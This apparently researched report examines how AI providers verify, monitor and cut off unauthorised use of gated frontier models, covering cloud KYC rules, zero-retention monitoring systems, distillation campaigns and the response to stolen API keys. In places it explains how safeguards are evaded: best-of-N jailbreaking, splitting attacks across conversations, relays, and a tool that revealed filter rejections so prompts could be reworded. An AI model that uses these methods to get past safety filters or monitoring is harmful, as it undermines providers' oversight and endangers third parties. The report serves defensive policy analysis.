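OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue members affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, but didn't promise to approve them. OpenAI doesn't say what the fault was or whether it had let in anyone who should have been rejected.

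Even a small error rate affects many people if a provider has many customers. Suppose a provider with a million customers asks for identification whenever its detector flags someone, and it flags 1% of honest customers. If 3% of those people have no accepted document, about 300 honest customers would lose their accounts. Banning everyone flagged would hurt about 10,000, so asking for identification is much gentler. But the 300 would probably include many migrants and people from poorer countries, who are less likely to have an accepted document.

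Identity checks also create new risks for customers who pass them. Another company now holds copies of the customer's passport and face, and a face can't be changed after a leak the way a password can. As more services ask for ID, a lookalike page that asks for it will also seem less strange.

Binding excludes fewer people but requires more work. A large firm can run a certificate authority and renew its certificates on time, but a lone developer who forgets to renew one may find that the product has stopped working overnight. A developer who works from cafés has no fixed IP address to put on an allowlist. Physical keys can go missing. A Daybreak member who has lost every login method needs a saved recovery key and must then wait 48 hours. Without the recovery key, the member may lose the account permanently.

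These burdens are easier to justify for a gated model because it has few users, most of them work for organisations with technical staff, and one unauthorised user can do much more harm. Even so, a two-person security firm may hesitate to accept unlimited liability for a stolen credential, although its work may be as useful as a bank's. For general models, a provider can keep the strictest checks for accounts that are heavily used or look suspicious, and let small customers start without them. Relay operators will then try to keep each account small, so the provider has to be good at linking accounts.

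## Would identity checks by cloud and compute providers help?

A model developer can check only its own customers. Some researchers and officials want companies that rent out computing power, such as AWS, Microsoft and Google, to verify their customers' identities too and report certain uses to the government. These checks could reveal who is training large models and help investigators find out who rented a server. They would do much less about stolen or resold access to a hosted model, because the person misusing the model doesn't rent any computers.

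### From an executive order to a stalled rule

Identity checks on cloud customers began as a measure against hackers, who rent a server, attack from it and move to another before investigators catch up. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also called for the companies to report any foreigner who rents computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

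Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for identity checks as a way to oversee AI. A provider that rents out chips can see how much a customer uses them and can cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

The Commerce Department put both orders into one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. Two months later, Heim and several colleagues examined the wider role of compute providers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They divided customer verification into checking identity, identifying the kind of job a customer is running, and adding up the computing power used.

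The rule then seems to have stalled. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training but left the 2021 order in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, so it doesn't show the rule's status in late 2026, but there appears to be no final rule.

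Congress has since turned to a related gap. US law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) says that the Commerce Department therefore can't require a licence for remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would let it do so, and McCormick is a sponsor of the Senate version. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate banking committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it on 30 July as still moving through Congress.

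A cloud company would have to know its customers to tell which of them needed a licence under the bill, although the bill itself is not a KYC rule. It also concerns rented chips, not hosted models. The European Union's AI Act sets a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, but the resulting duties fall on the model's developer, not on the company that rents out the computers.

### What a provider would have to do

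The Commerce Department's rule and Egan and Heim's scheme differ most in whom they cover:

| | Proposed rule, 2024 | Egan and Heim, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to verify | All foreign customers, even on free trials | Any customer about to cross a high threshold |
| Information to collect | Name, address, source of payment, email, phone, network addresses | Proof of incorporation, directors, owners' nationality and ID numbers, purpose of the work |
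| Records to keep | Identity records, for two years after the account closes or was last used | Decisions to provide or refuse computing power above the threshold |
| Reports to the government | Foreigners' training of certain large models; a yearly certificate | Customers who match a high-risk profile |
| Threshold for training | For the department to set later | Roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, with regular reviews |

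Under the rule, a provider would ask all customers for basic details but would have to verify only foreigners. It could use documents or other methods, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. For a company, it would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. The provider would need a plan for customers it couldn't verify, such as refusing the account or watching it more closely.

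Egan and Heim's scheme would require far more information from far fewer customers. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of projects would have reached the threshold in 2023. A provider could apply the threshold without reading anyone's data, because it already bills by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations. The provider would have more trouble telling what the operations are for, since running a popular model can use as much computing power as training one, and some cloud services are built so that even the provider can't see what is running. Egan and Heim suggest looking at which chips a customer orders and how they are to be connected.

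### Training a model and using one

These schemes are much better suited to finding an unauthorized training run than misuse of a hosted model. Someone training a large model rents thousands of chips for weeks, but a person sending prompts to Claude doesn't rent any. Anthropic supplies the computing power, so if a cloud company owns the chips, its customer is Anthropic.

Illicit distillation also takes far less computation than training a frontier model. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A model needs roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If an illicit distillation campaign collected ten billion tokens from such a model, generating them would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, or one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Training another model of the same size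 on those tokens would take about three times as many operations, still far too few to trigger a check.

Egan and Heim deliberately left the running of models out of their scheme. The Commerce Department's rule also leaves most of it out, because the rule defines the services it covers as those on which customers can run software they choose. A company that only answers prompts doesn't offer such a service, so Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have had no duties under the rule as sellers of model access.

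The rule could still have helped indirectly. Thieves and relay operators need servers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security meant its definition to include proxy services too. The person called frkoo used ten rented AWS servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for credentials. If frkoo rented them as a foreign customer, AWS would have had to verify the name behind the account under the rule and keep it on record for at least two years. An investigator who traced the scan to those servers would have had a person to look for, or at least a false identity and a payment record.

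### A thief, a shell company and a reseller

An identity check would not catch a thief who takes over the cloud account of a customer who has already passed it, because the name on the account is still correct. Under the proposed rule, providers would record the network addresses that a foreign customer used to reach or manage the account, with dates and times, and those records could later help show when the thief got in. But the rule would not apply to accounts owned entirely by Americans, so a thief who took over a US company's account would leave only the records that the provider keeps anyway.

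A shell company would have a harder time, because the provider would have to ask who owns and controls it, not just accept a certificate of incorporation. That would stop a careless operator, but a careful one could pay an American to pose as the owner, or divide the company among five people with 20% each so that nobody reached the 25% threshold. The provider would then have to work out who was really in control, and the rule requires only "reasonable due diligence." The rule also counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a foreign operator's helper there might escape verification.

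The rule is strictest for resellers, but only if they disclose that they are resellers. A US reseller would have the same duties as the cloud company. A foreign one would need its own programme for verifying customers, and the cloud company would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had failed to fix a problem. A relay would probably avoid these duties because it sells a model's answers rather than computing power. It would also have a strong incentive to describe itself as an ordinary software firm.

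Egan and Heim's threshold works badly for resellers, because the combined use of, say, 1,000 small customers may cross it although none of them is training anything large. A developer could also hide a training project by dividing it among several providers. Egan and Heim would have providers ask about customers who sublet computing power, and share information with one another to find projects split among them.

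The scheme would therefore catch some shell companies and an open reseller that doesn't check its customers, but it would miss the thief and most relays.

### When a cloud company sells the model

A developer that sells access to a gated model directly can approve the customer and issue the credential itself, but when a cloud company sells the access, the work is divided. Suppose Anthropic approves a hospital to use a Mythos model through Bedrock. Anthropic has examined the hospital's application, but AWS holds the hospital's account, its payment details and the log of its requests. The hospital decides which employees can log in.

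Someone has to check that the AWS account belongs to the hospital Anthropic approved. If Anthropic passes on an account number that the applicant typed into a form, and AWS opens the model to that account, each company may assume the other has checked who owns it. The same problem arises if the hospital sells a subsidiary along with its cloud account. The safest arrangement is for AWS to confirm the account's legal owner to Anthropic before opening the model, and again whenever the owner changes.

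The 2024 rule would have helped with this only by accident. Because AWS also rents out servers, it would have had to verify the identity of a foreign hospital that used its AWS account only for Claude. The rule would not have applied if the same hospital had bought Claude from Anthropic. It also would not have required AWS to check whether the hospital had permission to use a particular model.

The rule would also have been little help in applying the White House directive of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5. It would have classified accounts as American or foreign, but foreign employees may use an American company's account. A foreign national working in California would have counted as a US person under the rule but was barred under the directive.

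### Objections and replies

The Commerce Department asked for comments in September 2021, before it drafted the rule, and received 21. Most commenters expected high costs. The department responded by letting each provider design checks to fit its size and risks, and by offering exemptions to companies with good programmes against abuse. It estimated that each check would take an employee 20 minutes on average. At that rate, a provider with a million new foreign customers a year would need about 170 full-time staff to do the checks.

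The department estimated the total annual cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because the department didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. It counted 25 large providers for the low estimate. For the high estimate, it added every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it thought most would not be affected.

Others worried about privacy, particularly under European and Californian law. The department dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and would have made providers limit which employees could see the records. It argued that the remaining information was either not protected by those laws or covered by exceptions.

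Some commenters warned that customers would move to foreign cloud companies because of a separate power in the rule, which would have let the department restrict accounts from a whole country. The department promised to consider the harm to US companies before using that power. It also agreed not to treat a US provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers, which may have given customers another way around the check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes that governments or an international body require large compute providers to refuse unverified customers above a threshold. Customers could still avoid the check by moving unless every country with enough chips took part.

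The most serious objection was that skilled attackers would get past the check. The department replied indirectly that providers would have to update their checks every year as threats changed. Those updates might stop forged documents that worked the year before, but not someone paid to take the check in the attacker's place.

After the department published the rule, cloud companies objected to the reports on training. The i2Coalition, a trade group whose members would have had to comply, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be able to rely on what customers certified about their own models. This would make the reports useless against the customers who matter most, since they would have a reason to lie, though the request is understandable if a provider can't see what its customers are running.

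### What banks have learned

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking, where US law has required KYC checks and reports for decades. By their account, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports from banks rose sharply. A cloud rule without penalties would probably also see little compliance at first. The Commerce Department's version included civil and criminal penalties.

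Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers began splitting larger sums across days and accounts, which Congress then made a crime. Operators of account pools already split their requests in the same way, so a reporting threshold for each account would catch few of them.

Shell companies remained a problem for banks too. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected a new rule to help by requiring companies registered in the United States to name the people who control them. But in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted US companies from the rule, so a cloud provider would have no such federal list to check for the owners of an American shell company.

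LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so benefits if the task looks large, estimated that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022. By comparison, the 2024 federal budget gave the responsible regulator $229 million. Neither the spending nor the number of reports shows how much money laundering the checks prevented. The checks have at least given investigators records to follow, and 166 national units now exchange financial intelligence through a network that has no equivalent among cloud companies.

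### What US agencies asked for in September 2026

The US government took a different approach to distillation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic has also accused five of them, including Zhipu, which the advisory calls by its newer name, Z.AI. The sixth is StepFun.

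NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes requests that reach the models through the developers' own endpoints, cloud companies, relays and aggregators (services that offer many models through one connection). Some aggregators automatically hide information about the user. If one route closes, the software switches to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

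The agencies asked AI companies to take three steps at once:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.
- Subtly change the answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less for training.
- Compare activity across model developers, cloud companies and aggregators.

None of these steps is an identity check, and the second step is also risky for honest customers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advise against telling a suspect about the change, because a distiller would then look for a way around it. A company testing a model with thousands of questions might therefore get worse answers without knowing why.

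The advisory is not neutral. CISA's acting director said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies" (quoted in Pogorelec (2026), *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*). The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but do not say that it ordered them. 三村 (2026), in *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど*, notes that the agencies did not publish the access logs behind their accusations, and that the advisory imposes no sanctions. China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day.

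The third step is the one that identity checks could support. Anthropic could count the fraudulent accounts on its own service, but when an operator spreads requests over three companies, each sees only part of the campaign. If all three had verified the owner's identity, they could match the accounts by name. Otherwise, they have to compare payment details and network addresses, some of which an aggregator may have hidden.

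Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that US antitrust law might restrict competitors from sharing this information, and asked the government for guidance. SecureWorld points out that the 2026 advisory still doesn't specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection the companies would need.

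## How closely can a provider watch without breaking its privacy promises?

Prompts are often the best evidence of misuse, but many business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs after answering each request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this protection because their prompts can contain account records, diagnoses or legal advice. A cloud platform may also withhold its customers' prompts from the model's developer.

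A provider can still learn something about a ZDR customer. OpenAI, for example, treats account details, usage statistics and billing records as separate from customer content, so ZDR doesn't remove them. Automated checks can also examine a request while the service is handling it. But if a request looks suspicious, the provider can't go back and read the customer's earlier ones.

### What each level of monitoring catches

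The least intrusive level of monitoring uses only metadata, such as the account, network address, time, model and number of tokens. Metadata would have been enough to catch the contractors who used Mythos Preview, because they requested a model outside their assigned work. But it would not expose an employee of a vetted security firm who used the firm's usual computer, during office hours, to plan a break-in at a company that never hired the firm, because the metadata would look the same as on any other working day.

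An automated check may catch this employee without storing any text. A classifier reads each prompt and reply as it passes through and records only a verdict, such as "cyberattack, high severity". It would probably catch a request to write ransomware for a named hospital, but it can miss someone who spreads the work over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

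Suppose an attacker asks five such questions, and each is three times as common among attackers as among legitimate users. One question is far too little evidence to justify an alarm. If the five are independent evidence, their ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, but a provider that has stored only five verdicts of "no violation" can't calculate this. It could store the ratios instead, but they don't show how the questions relate to each other, and five questions about one company's network are much stronger evidence of an attack than five about unrelated products.

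Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets past the model's refusals. This example is a weaker argument for storing text, because if the classifier flags most of the failed attempts, hundreds of flags on one account would be enough to expose the attacker.

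If the provider stores the text, its staff can read related requests together. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. One agent's task might look ordinary, but staff who saw all the tasks could recognise the attack. Staff can also clear an honest customer whose question the classifier flagged.

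Reading users' text doesn't help detect unauthorized use when the text itself is harmless. Someone who borrows a login to build a website sends the same requests an approved user would. Investigators also can't read text that has been deleted. If a provider deletes text after 30 days and discovers a theft 45 days after it began, it has lost the text from the first 15 days.

### Anthropic's change of course

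From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models, even from customers who had ZDR. The rule also covered Fable 5, which is generally available but shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests.

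Customers on Amazon Bedrock had a particular reason to object, because with earlier Claude models their prompts and outputs had stayed inside AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that they now had to let AWS send this data to Anthropic, where staff could review it. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that if data no longer stayed inside AWS, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

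On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across several requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites the Wall Street Journal's view that OpenAI was trying to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also combines zero data retention with monitoring. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses that wanted to use the models with sensitive information.

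EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the EFS public beta in late November. For nearly three months, Anthropic relied on checks of individual requests for these customers, without the retention it had called essential. It may have judged large, well-known companies to be low risk. But it also cited the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason for monitoring, and thieves can steal credentials from well-known companies too.

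### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank turns on all the privacy options in EFS. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec, monitoring then works like this:

1. An employee sends Claude a request, and the existing safeguards check it on its own.
2. The service transfers the prompt and reply to the bank's own cloud storage, where the bank's keys encrypt them. Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer.
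3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen or leaked credentials, and for AI agents that go beyond their instructions.
4. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies.
5. The bank's security team retrieves the case, looks up the conversations in the bank's storage and decides what happened.

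Anthropic's software still has to read the text to analyse it, so the privacy promise is mainly about people. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's may read the conversations, and Anthropic may not use them for training. On Bedrock and on Google's version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stays in that company's environment. Storage in the customer's account, the customer's own keys and fully automated review are separate options that the customer has to turn on individually. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays for the storage.

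The announcement lists the types of misuse but gives no threshold for creating a case. It also doesn't specify whether Anthropic itself would act on a case, for example by suspending a key.

The bank is in a good position to investigate a stolen credential because it can ask the employee whether the requests were theirs. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A theft that begins on Friday night could continue all weekend if nobody reads the cases until Monday.

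Sending the alert to the customer doesn't help if the customer is misusing the model. A relay operator with its own account would be warned that it had been detected. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering EFS only to eligible organisations, but a shell company might qualify, or a manager at a legitimate company might be selling access.

A thief with an administrator's cloud credential might also be able to delete the stored conversations or the cases. The bank can make this harder by keeping them in a separate cloud account that its everyday administrators can't change.

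Thieves who rotate among several customers' keys are also hard to detect. The French-speaking hacktivist's requests would have been spread across many customers' storage, so no customer's security team could have seen the whole campaign. Anthropic designed EFS to find patterns across accounts, but its announcement doesn't explain whether the software can compare different customers' conversations. If it can't, the provider has to link the conversations through network addresses and other metadata.

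OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives its category and severity. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account, even if a dishonest customer ignores the alert. But OpenAI would be acting on evidence its staff can't read, and an honest customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the conversations that ZDR was meant to protect.

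### What the providers keep

The terms depend on the model and the company that serves it. The table shows what data each company keeps for abuse monitoring when a customer has no exemption.

| Service | Text kept | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Prompts and replies, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | AWS |
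| Claude Fable models on Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody |
| Claude Fable models on Google Cloud | All traffic, for 30 days | Google |

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models. It may then store the customer's text in encrypted form, but staff may read the text only if the law requires it. OpenAI may also keep text that its classifiers flag, and have staff read it, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which protects honest customers but gives a dishonest one time to stop. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, even under ZDR.

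Amazon no longer sends Bedrock customers' text to Anthropic or any other developer. AWS's *Data retention* says that when a developer requires human review, AWS does the review itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for Fable, AWS reviews only traffic that a classifier has flagged, but *Data retention* allows review of any request. Keeping the text within AWS answers Securosis's objection, but makes it harder to detect someone who splits an attack between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, because neither company has all the text.

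AWS also blocks requests to Fable from an account whose owner has set retention to zero. An intruder with an administrator's key to that account would have to change the setting before using Fable, but the owner can forbid that change across the whole organisation.

Anthropic describes the terms for using its models through Google and Microsoft. On Google Cloud, customers must allow retention before they can use a Fable model. The retained text stays on Google Cloud, but members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme must share data with Anthropic. On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for hosted models, the retention setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero data retention needs a second subscription to use these models. In 2025, Microsoft described a system for OpenAI's models on Azure that uses classifiers to check prompts and replies for repeated signs of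 abuse.

A customer can't rely on the provider's copy to investigate a theft. AWS may keep text for safety review, but the customer can't retrieve it, and Bedrock customers have to turn on their own prompt logging. One of OpenAI's main endpoints stores responses for 30 days by default, but zero data retention (ZDR) turns this off. OpenAI's compliance logs for business customers also last only 30 days, so customers who want a longer record have to download them. If a customer has ZDR and no logs of its own, there may be no copy of the text a thief sent. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that ZDR moves the burden of an investigation to the customer but doesn't remove it.

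### Watching honest users

Almost everyone whose text a provider stores is innocent, but they still have secrets, and a store of everyone's conversations is an attractive target for thieves.

Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the June version of the policy, adds that the reviewers' software prevents them from copying or downloading text. These are sensible limits on curious employees, but customers have to trust Anthropic to enforce them.

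Systems that let only software read the text still require trust. Gogia thinks such monitoring is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali suggests remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. A customer could check the statement before allowing the software to decrypt anything. But every software update changes what the customer has to check, and Tetali lists updates and appeals among the unsolved problems.

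EFS may also give employees less privacy from their employer. An employee might ask Claude about an illness or a complaint against a manager. With EFS, the employer controls the storage that holds the conversation, and its own security team investigates any alert. To protect its staff, a company could require a case number before anyone opens a conversation.

### Duties to other people

Some customers may not be allowed to let a provider's staff read their data. In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which are all subject to rules about who may see them. A company that lets another firm hold its data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. The Next Web notes that letting the provider retain data is awkward to approve under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

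The providers respond by leaving the text with the customer and using software to monitor it. Several companies praise this approach in Anthropic's announcement, but Anthropic chose the quotations, and some of those companies helped design EFS. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS more cautiously that such systems may help with privacy laws, depending on how the provider builds them and what regulators decide. A firm whose contracts forbid any outside processing would still have the same problem, because the provider's software reads the text.

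Relays expose people who have no agreement with the provider. Suppose a clinic buys a cheap transcription service that secretly uses a relay. The patients' words pass through the relay to the model, and neither the patients nor the clinic knows. If the provider stores the text, it holds another copy of the patients' records. ZDR would give them little protection, though, because the relay can keep and sell its own copy. The provider's access limits and deletion rules also cover these records, but the patients can't appeal or ask for deletion if they don't know the provider has them.

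Stolen keys create a similar problem for the victim. Under EFS, a thief's conversations would go into the key owner's storage along with the owner's own. If the thief sold access through a relay, the owner's security staff might have to read strangers' private conversations, or records stolen from another company, to find out how the key was used.

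## What should be done once unauthorized use is suspected?

An alert, a strange bill or an outside tip only suggests that someone is misusing a credential, so its owner and the provider must act before they are sure. The owner can usually tell which requests are not its own, while the provider can block requests fastest and see whether the same intruder is using other accounts. They should talk early and by phone, because the intruder may be reading their email and would have time to prepare.

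### The order of the response

| Step | Credential's owner | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Ask the people who use the key about the suspect requests | Call a contact whose details are older than the suspect activity |
| Limit | Lower caps and quotas; switch off models nobody needs | Slow the account down; withdraw its permission for gated models |
| Revoke | Deactivate the key, end sessions, block temporary credentials | Reject the credential and anything issued from it |
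| Search | List every user, key and service account created since the theft | Look for the intruder's addresses and software in other accounts |
| Establish what the intruder asked | Save the logs and read any stored prompts | Save the text before it expires; look for dangerous answers |
| Notify | The provider, regulators, people whose data the intruder reached | The owner, other victims, the authorities |
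| Restore | Issue a new, narrower credential for each program | Return access in stages, with gated models last |

The owner can take these steps out of order. Lowering a quota is easy to undo, so the owner can do it while someone is still making calls to confirm the theft.

If someone has switched on a model that nobody approved, the company needs little further confirmation of unauthorized use. Mandiant advises treating this as a critical incident, which may mean waking someone up at night. Switching on a model usually takes high privileges, so the intruder can probably reach the company's files and databases too.

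The search for new credentials has to start from the activity log, because intruders sometimes delete the service accounts they create. It also has to go back far enough to cover any period when the intrusion went unnoticed. David describes a case at a Singapore logistics group in which a credential had been on sale on a criminal marketplace for a month before anyone noticed. The intruder got in by reusing a live login session, probably stolen by malware on a device the company didn't manage. The investigators found that the intruder had left nothing behind, but the company would still have needed to clean that device before issuing new logins.

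*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attacker who registered a domain resembling the name of one of the victim's internal computers and used it to supply the company's AI access to a reseller called newapi.pro. Someone skimming the logs for strange names could easily miss such a domain. When counting the intruder's model calls, an investigator should also include InvokeModelWithResponseStream, a log name listed in Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking*.

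With a gated model, the answers the intruder received matter more than the charges to the account. If the intruder obtained a working attack on a piece of software, the software's maker needs a warning, even though the maker has no connection to the stolen account. If neither the account owner nor the provider kept the text, the token counts at least show how much the model wrote. An attack program is unlikely to fit in forty answers of 50 tokens each, but could easily fit in forty of 5,000.

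### Why deleting a key may not be enough

A thief can use a long-term AWS key to request temporary credentials that last up to 36 hours. AWS accepts these until they expire, even if the key has been deleted. If the thief obtains 36-hour credentials at 9:00 on Monday and the owner deletes the key at 9:30, the credentials still work until 21:00 on Tuesday. At the average rate in Google's million-dollar case, the thief could make another 2.2 million model calls before then.

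AWS checks permissions on every request, so the owner can stop the thief by adding a rule that denies all actions to the user or role behind the credential. For a role, the owner can limit the rule to credentials issued before a certain time, so that legitimate programs can request new ones and keep running. On Google Cloud, deleting a service account's key also leaves the tokens already issued from it working, usually for up to an hour, unless the owner disables the service account itself.

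An intruder who controls several roles may be able to use one to renew access to another, so the owner has to block them all at the same time.

After someone steals a user's session token, the owner has to sign the user out everywhere as well as change the password.

Deactivating a suspect key is better than deleting it straight away. Either step stops a thief from using the key, but the owner can switch a deactivated key back on if the alarm is false.

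### Caps and quotas

Sugue reports that Mandiant and Google also recommend spending caps, a quota for each model, and limits on which models a key can use. A quota takes effect at once because the service checks it before running the model, while a spending cap depends on billing data, which may arrive late.

Suppose a firm never sends its main model more than 10 requests a minute and sets the quota at 50. In a flood like the one CrowdStrike saw, about 102,000 requests would arrive each minute, and the service would refuse all but 50. That keeps the bill down, but the thief can still make 72,000 requests a day, which is more than enough for one person's work. The thief can also use up the quota, leaving none for the firm's own software.

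The most useful quota for a gated model is zero in every project that doesn't need it. Quotas and caps do little against an intruder who wants only forty answers a day from a project with a legitimate need for the model.

### Cutting access or watching first

Revoking a credential stops the harm done with it but also alerts the intruder. If the provider watches for a while first, it may find the intruder's other accounts and remove them all at once.

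Suppose a relay runs 1,000 accounts that each take 100 answers a day, and the provider has found 200 of them. It could ban these at once and keep banning their replacements as fast as the operator opens them. That would stop 20,000 answers a day, or 560,000 over four weeks. Or it could watch for a week, find 900 accounts and ban them all. If the operator needed three weeks to replace them, this would stop 1.89 million answers in the same four weeks. But if the operator had spare accounts ready, as Alibaba allegedly did, and was back in two days, it would stop only 180,000, and banning at once would have been better. (All the figures are invented.)

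So watching is worthwhile if the operator can't rebuild quickly, but the provider rarely knows beforehand whether they can. The calculation also treats every answer as equally harmful. That is reasonable for illicit distillation or cheap resale, where the operator needs many answers and each one is worth little.

If a gated model has dangerous abilities, the provider should cut off the suspected intruder's access at once, even at the risk of losing their trail. One answer that contains a working attack on a hospital's systems could do most of the harm, and a later ban can't undo it. Intruders can also act quickly on what they get. Anthropic reports that one case linked to ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. The provider also has less to learn by watching, because a model that requires individual approval leaves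 little room for a pool of thousands of accounts.

A provider that leaves access open to watch a suspected intruder should also consider who could be harmed. Watching a pool of fake accounts mostly uses the provider's own computing power. If the intruder is using a stolen key, an honest customer gets the bill, and the thief may attack other people in the meantime. In that case, the provider should ask the customer before it starts watching, promise to refund the charges and set a date for ending the access. If the thief starts attacking someone, the provider has to end the access immediately.

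The provider can sometimes stop the unauthorized use and keep investigating by withdrawing the account's permission for the gated model but leaving its access to ordinary models in place. The intruder will get an error, but may not know whether the provider has noticed the intrusion or the account has lost the permission for some other reason. Cutting access also doesn't erase existing records, so investigators can keep using them to trace the intruder's other accounts.

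### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued people who had used its customers' stolen keys. The fullest account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings.

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images with Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. Microsoft gated the service by accepting only customers who met its criteria. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told a court that it didn't know exactly how the group responsible had obtained all of them, but *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, its blog post about the case, says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources.

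The group allegedly used two programs. One, called de3u, let users request pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E model through a simple page, without writing code. It also tried to stop the service from rewriting their prompts, and showed them when a filter had rejected one, which helped them learn how to word the next. The other program was a relay, apparently a version of the OAI Reverse Proxy that Sysdig had seen in its first LLMjacking case. It added a stolen key to each request before forwarding the request to Microsoft. It also logged the prompts and saved the pictures on a rented AWS server in Virginia.

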